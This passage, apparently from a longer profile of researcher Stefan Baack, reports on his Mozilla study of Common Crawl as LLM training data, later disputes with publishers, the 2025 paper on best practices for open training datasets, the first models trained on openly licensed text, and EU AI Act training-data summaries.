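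The effect of these faults on a finished model is harder to show. Dodge and colleagues tested a model trained partly on C4 and found that it tended to associate "Jewish" with positive descriptions and "Arab" with negative ones. The text around "Jewish" in C4 was also more positive than the text around "Arab". They noted that this was a correlation and that they had not shown that the text caused the model's associations.

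More recent research casts doubt on whether filtering even makes models more capable. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), larger models trained for long enough became better at predicting text with an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl than with any of five filtered subsets. The samples were small compared with commercial training data, and the result does not show whether the models produced more harmful text, which was Baack's main concern.

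### His verdict and recommendations

Baack concluded that Common Crawl had made AI development more open and more competitive. Researchers and small companies could not have collected so much text themselves. Outsiders can also inspect C4 and Pile-CC, unlike a company's private data, and studies like the one on C4 depend on that access.

But he thought many developers had used the archive carelessly. They reused C4 and Pile-CC without addressing the datasets' known faults, and the common filters mostly targeted pornography, leaving in racist and misogynist text. Developers then had to suppress the resulting harmful output through fine-tuning, which relies on data workers who often have poor working conditions.

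He wanted Common Crawl to be much clearer about the biases in its data, its finances and how it makes decisions. It could let communities suggest pages that its link-based ranking misses. It could also change its terms of use so that anyone training an LLM on the archive has to say so, much as some Creative Commons licences require credit.

The attribution rule would require few resources, but it might not affect the companies that disclose the least. Baack noted that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, so they could use those instead of Common Crawl. Common Crawl would also need a way to find out who had used its data.

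He recommended that AI developers filter or label more kinds of harmful content, document the process, and use a wider variety of filtered versions of Common Crawl, because what counts as offensive differs between cultures. His example of a better attempt was RefinedWeb, from the Technology Innovation Institute. Its makers avoided classifiers and blocked pages using a list of 4.6 million web addresses that the University of Toulouse had designed mainly for schools. But they too filtered only for adult content.

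He also proposed organisations dedicated to filtering Common Crawl. AI developers had made the popular filtered versions for their own models and did not update them after publication, even when others found faults. A dedicated organisation could keep improving its version and answer to the public for its choices. Baack did not work out who would pay for this. In the long term, he wanted developers to rely less on Common Crawl and more on datasets that people had carefully selected.

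### What has happened since

The study is often cited as evidence of Common Crawl's importance. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites it to explain why developers filter the archive, and Press Gazette quoted it in June 2026 when reporting on a dispute with publishers.

Common Crawl also uses Baack's figure, displaying "64%" at the top of its overview page and crediting the Mozilla study further down. But the headline reads "LLMs trained on Common Crawl data", without a date or the words "at least", so a visitor could easily take it for a current statistic.

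Despite its title, the report has little on what Common Crawl cost. US tax filings show that Elbaz's foundation gave Common Crawl around $4 million between 2007 and 2022, and Microsoft gave $155,000. OpenAI and Anthropic then donated $250,000 each in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Together, those two gifts were roughly twice Common Crawl's average yearly donations up to 2022. Common Crawl describes donations from AI companies as a small fraction of its needs, which may be true now that it has about 18 staff.

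The largest dispute began on 4 November 2025, when Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl had given AI companies a "back door" to paywalled news articles. Publishers had asked the foundation to remove their articles, but Reisner found them still in the archive. He wrote that the foundation "appears to be lying to publishers", as quoted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*. Common Crawl's search tool also wrongly showed "no captures" for more than 1,000 domains, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

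Common Crawl replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), denying that it had lied to anyone or gone behind paywalls. Both sides may be right about the paywalls, because some news sites send the full article and then hide it with code that runs in the reader's browser. A crawler that saves only the HTML gets the whole text without logging in.

Common Crawl's reply supports part of Reisner's account of removals. Common Crawl said it cannot edit its archive files after publication, so it leaves the articles out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. The articles stay in the old files, which anyone can download. Common Crawl denied having claimed that removal was complete.

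In April 2026 the trade group News/Media Alliance wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In June another group, Digital Content Next, sent a cease and desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting protected content from the group's members and remove what it already had, according to Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026). Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, declined to comment on that letter.

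Some of Common Crawl's recent projects resemble Baack's recommendations. In December 2024 it began inviting speakers of languages other than English to submit web addresses, which is similar to his idea of asking communities for help. In 2026 it released a test for language-detection software covering 109 languages, made with EleutherAI and others. It also added a public tool for looking up a domain's harmonic centrality over time, described in *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026). Baack may have had little influence on these projects, since the crawl engineer had already told him in 2023 that language diversity would be the engineer's first priority if he had more time and resources.

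Common Crawl does not appear to have adopted the attribution rule. Publishers now want stricter terms than Baack proposed. In its April letter, the News/Media Alliance asked Common Crawl to ban all use of its archive for AI.

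## What did he and his collaborators propose for open training data?

In his Common Crawl report, Baack argued that AI developers should rely more on datasets that people had carefully curated. His next project was about how to build them. On 11 June 2024, Mozilla and EleutherAI brought 30 scholars and practitioners to Amsterdam for a workshop called the Dataset Convening. Participants included people from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Pleias, a French AI company, according to re:publica's *Community Insights*. Seven months later, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) published the group's recommendations and the problems it had not solved in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*.

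The paper starts with the decline in transparency about training data. Google and Meta once described theirs in some detail, but by 2024 the leading companies disclosed very little, partly for fear of copyright lawsuits. Developers who use only public domain and openly licensed works face much less risk of being sued and can publish the whole dataset.

Baack and Kasia Odrozek of Mozilla led the project with Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI. Odrozek directed Mozilla's Insights team, and Biderman had worked on The Pile at EleutherAI. Both had reviewed Baack's Common Crawl report.

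Several of the 35 other authors were building the datasets they discussed. Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of Pleias, worked on its Common Corpus, and Sebastian Majstorovic of EleutherAI worked on the Common Pile, the successor to The Pile. Guilherme Penedo of Hugging Face was first author of the paper on RefinedWeb, which Baack had praised in his report. The authors therefore knew the practical problems well, but many of their examples of good practice were their own projects. Another author, Maximilian Gahntz, who leads the Mozilla Foundation's work on AI policy, later studied whether AI companies follow European disclosure rules.

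### Three tiers of openness

People use "open dataset" for very different things, so the authors defined three tiers. Each one adds a requirement to the tier before it.

| Tier | What the builders provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replicable | Enough documentation for someone else to build a very similar dataset | mC4, a multilingual version of C4 |
| Replicable and open access | The dataset itself, free to download | Dolma, FineWeb |
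| Fully open | The right to use, change and share the dataset and every work in it | Common Pile, Common Corpus |

The definition of "openly licensed" comes from the Open Knowledge Foundation, whose German branch Baack had studied for his master's thesis.

A licence for a dataset does not license the works in it. Many people believe that Dolma, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, is openly licensed because it has a permissive licence called ODC-By. But that licence covers only the institute's rights in the collection as a whole. Some countries recognise such rights because collecting and arranging material takes work. The people who wrote the web pages in Dolma still own their text, just as poets keep their copyright when the editor of an anthology lets others reprint the selection.

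### Which works are free to use?

The group agreed on seven principles, though finding enough text that meets them is harder. Under these principles, dataset builders should foster competition, make their work reproducible so that outsiders can hold them accountable, minimise harm and respect people's preferences, improve diversity, give something back to those who supply data, work with like-minded organisations such as libraries, and preserve data for the long term.

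A program can easily detect that a web page links to a Creative Commons licence, but it can't determine what the licence covers. A blogger may have illustrated an ordinary copyrighted article with a Creative Commons photograph, so that the licence covers only the photograph. EleutherAI and its partners searched 52 Common Crawl crawls for such licences, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand. They kept a domain only if everything on it had a Creative Commons licence, which excluded openly licensed articles on websites that also had other material.

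A work's licence label can also be false because of "license laundering", in which someone republishes another person's work under a licence they had no right to give. To limit this, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own material. Pleias had relied on the licence shown on YouTube when it built YouTube-Commons, a dataset that contains transcripts of about two million videos.

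Kandpal and colleagues left YouTube-Commons and OpenAlex, a large catalogue of scientific papers, out of their dataset because they did not trust the licence information. Common Corpus uses both sources. The two datasets that Baack and colleagues named as fully open were therefore built to different standards of proof for licences, and the reliability of the top tier depends on how well those licences were checked.

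### Public domain books that nobody can get

Books are valuable for training because they contain long, complex texts. American books from before 1929 were in the public domain when the group met, but they contain the language and prejudices of their time. Many newer books are also in the public domain, because copyright in American books published between 1929 and 1963 lapsed unless the owner renewed it. The New York Public Library estimated that about 480,000 of these books are in the public domain, but there is no reliable list of them.

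EleutherAI tried to build a list of public domain books by matching copyright registrations with renewals. Some renewal records were unstructured, so the team used an LLM to extract the details. In a test, the LLM got 96.58% of titles and 97.20% of registration numbers right. The team assumed that a book would be wrongly listed as public domain only if both were wrong, and estimated that this would happen to about 380 of 424,059 books.

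This estimate also assumes the two errors are independent, but a badly scanned form could easily spoil both the title and the number. If every wrong number came with a wrong title, the total would be almost 12,000 books.

A perfect list of books would still not provide their text. Google scanned many of the world's digitised books in partnership with libraries, but it does not offer unrestricted bulk access even to those it considers public domain. Libraries and archives often make users sign agreements that limit what they can do with the scans. By the time of the 2025 paper, EleutherAI had identified about 500,000 books it believed to be free to use, but it did not know how many it could get in digital form. Kandpal and colleagues do not list these books among the sources for the first version of the Common Pile.

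### Withdrawal against reproducibility

Baack and colleagues wanted people to be able to remove their work from a published dataset. They also wanted researchers to be able to reproduce experiments, which requires the same data each time, but every removal changes the dataset. Old copies also usually stay online after a removal.

EleutherAI and Pleias chose opposite sides of this conflict. EleutherAI wanted the Common Pile to be a standard dataset that researchers could use for years to compare models, so it didn't plan to change the dataset after publication. Pleias wanted a community to keep improving Common Corpus, much as volunteers improve Wikipedia.

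Baack and his collaborators recommended that builders plan for removals of text from the start, document them, control which versions are available, and encourage users to switch to the latest one. They did not choose between allowing removals and keeping experiments reproducible. Good records would let a researcher see how two versions differ, but not repeat an experiment exactly, because that requires the withdrawn text.

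Better tools could reduce withdrawals. Robots.txt mostly specifies who may crawl a website, not how they may use the data. Some owners who object to AI training therefore block Common Crawl entirely, which also hurts researchers who have nothing to do with AI. Baack and his colleagues wanted machine-readable signals that distinguish between uses.

### Practices and policy proposals

Much of the practical advice is about keeping records. Builders should save the address, licence and crawl date of each document, explain why they chose each source, and publish the code they used. If they employed people to label or filter data, they should describe the working conditions.

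Some recommendations follow from the faults Baack had found in filtered versions of Common Crawl. Builders should say what they mean by "high-quality data", since the term has no fixed definition, and check whether a list of banned words also removes medical articles. They should involve speakers of other languages in finding sources and not rely heavily on machine translation to fill the gaps. The Common Pile team also gave back to its sources, for example by sending YouTube channels transcripts of their videos.

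Other problems need government action. Baack and his collaborators suggested that the EU and public libraries certify which works are in the public domain, and that certain institutions and companies be required to release data under an open licence after a set period. They also wanted public money for open datasets, because the people who build them give them away and so can't earn money by selling them.

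Their main legal proposal was a "safe harbor" that would let organisations correct licensing errors without an immediate threat of legal consequences. A dataset builder can check licences carefully and still be wrong, as the book records show, and a volunteer project may not survive a lawsuit. But the copyright owner would bear the harm until the error was corrected, and the correction would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The rule would also have to exclude companies that copy first and check only after a complaint. Baack and his collaborators left open how the safe harbor should work and how long the grace period should be.

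European developers were still asking for something similar in 2026. Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) conducted eight interviews, mostly with people building open models, for *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*. They found support for a safe harbour for developers who follow a standard procedure for respecting opt-outs. One project, HPLT, had spent €6 million on cleaning web data in 200 languages, but it was unclear whether it could legally share the result with others.

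### The first models

Baack and colleagues wrote that there were no models "trained at a meaningful scale" on openly licensed and public domain data. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention that Pleias had already trained some models on Common Corpus, so the statement depends on what scale counts as meaningful. Two papers in June 2025 gave a better idea of what can be done with such data.

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, described a multilingual dataset of about two trillion tokens and two small models trained on it. They wrote that these performed comparably to other models of their size. The results for the larger one, with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), are more mixed:

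| Test | Pleias 1.2B | Google's Gemma 3 1B | Allen Institute's OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP (grammar) | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.699 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 0.526 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 0.541 | 0.593 | 0.518 |

All three tests offer two options, so guessing would score about 0.5. The Pleias model was good at grammar but barely better than chance at the other two. OLMo was no better, so small models in general may struggle with these tests.

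The Common Pile gave stronger results. It contains eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, and Kandpal and colleagues used it to train two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters. The version trained on one trillion tokens beat models of similar size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and code but weak on everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues noted that the dataset has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports.

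These comparisons were with models from 2023. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests. The team doubled the training for the second Comma model to two trillion tokens by reusing the same mixture, going through some sources up to 16 times.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained otherwise identical models on different datasets. The one trained on their data beat the one trained on Common Corpus on every test, though Common Corpus has much less English and the tests were in English. The model trained on FineWeb, which contains copyrighted web pages, still did best on most tests.

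Openly licensed text is therefore enough to train a useful small model, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a large one. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They report that recent models with published training data sizes used 14 to 36 trillion tokens, 7 to 18 times as many as Common Corpus contains.

Newer projects have focused on single languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and Schlatt, 2025) presents 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text from 41 sources. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes the public part of the training data for a Dutch model, whose developers also used private text under special agreements.

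The 2025 paper had some direct influence on this work. Langlais and colleagues list six practices they followed from it, and Kandpal and colleagues shared an early draft at the convening and received Mozilla funding. But both teams included people who co-wrote the paper, so this is not evidence that outsiders have adopted its advice.

### Do other developers disclose their data?

Voluntary practices only affect developers who want to be open, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until a year later.

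Most companies seem to have waited to publish summaries of their training content. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best summary, for an open model from a Swiss initiative called Apertus, scored A for transparency and A+ for usefulness, while the Phi-4 document scored D and F.

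By 7 August, days after enforcement began, the total had risen to 39 summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, is at Trinity College Dublin. Its latest count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one.

Many of these summaries reveal little. Two Pleias models scored A+ for both transparency and usefulness, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+. In August the lab found that most providers named sources like Common Crawl without saying which version they had used. None listed the websites they had crawled themselves, although the official template asks for them. A publisher can't tell from such a summary whether its articles were in the training data.

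The grades are not legal judgments. The researchers count optional fields as mandatory, and a company that uses only licensed data can get a good grade more easily because it has less to explain. But legal pressure is growing. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

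### Baack's argument: open systems as stand-ins

In October 2025 Baack and Odrozek gave a joint keynote for the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open source software. They drew on the 2025 paper, but each made a separate argument.

Baack argued in *What should open source AI aspire to be?* that researchers can study open AI systems as proxies for closed ones because developers build both in similar ways. Many open projects began by recreating the work of companies like OpenAI, which published more before ChatGPT. Big companies also want open projects to stay compatible with their own technology. Meta, for example, can easily adopt what outsiders make with PyTorch, a programming framework it developed. Competitors such as DeepSeek publish their methods to catch up with the American leaders.

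Baack thought that open projects' dependence on big companies, which critics usually treat as a weakness, made open systems useful for research because they resemble the companies' own. He agreed that this dependence gives the companies power. He claimed that open systems can help identify where people make decisions and who should answer for them, not that they contain the same data as the companies' systems.

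The similarity is strongest in methods. The Comma and Pleias models both use an architecture based on Meta's Llama, and the EU summaries show that many companies use Common Crawl. Someone who has studied how Hugging Face filtered FineWeb knows what to ask OpenAI, such as which crawls it used and how much text it discarded. But OpenAI may have made different choices, which studying FineWeb won't reveal.

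Some open datasets resemble closed companies' training data more than others. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the top 1,000 domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. If FineWeb resembles what closed companies use, fully open datasets are poor stand-ins for closed ones, and datasets that are free to download but include copyrighted pages are better. Neither type would show what a company took from its users' conversations or bought from publishers.

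The argument is weakest when developers release a model's weights (its learned parameters) but not its data. Researchers can run such a model, examine its design and test its behaviour, but they can't see what data its developers collected, what they removed or why. Baack has mostly studied those decisions. DeepSeek publishes weights and technical methods, which makes it a good example for his argument about techniques. It is a bad example for training data, because its summary for DeepSeek-V4 scored D+ in both categories. The lab found no summary for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model.

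Baack urged the open source community to resist "openwashing", in which companies like Meta call a system open while withholding important parts of it. He also said that competition "currently" keeps much of the technology transparent, which suggests that the transparency may not last.

### Odrozek's argument: a laboratory for governance

Odrozek thought mirroring closed systems was "too small an ambition". She argued that every dataset reflects decisions about what to include and who decides, and that open projects should try more democratic ways of making datasets.

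Her example was the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where data providers choose who may use their data and for what purpose. Such data would not count as openly licensed under the 2025 paper's definition, which requires that anyone can use the data for any purpose. Odrozek replied that unrestricted access can lead to exploitation when a community has little power. For such communities, she said, openness can mean clear public rules and a documented origin. The 2025 paper is compatible with this view, since it states that not every dataset needs to be open access.

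The Dutch GPT-NL project has tried something similar. According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski, a group of data providers agreed on terms collectively and will receive a share of the revenue in proportion to how much data they contribute and how much of it the developers use. This arrangement attracted high-quality text, but the developers charge for commercial use of the model, partly to fund further work on it.

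Common Corpus is freer to use, but its governance is less developed. Pleias hoped a community like Wikipedia's would look after it, but at the time of the 2025 paper a few people still did most of the work.
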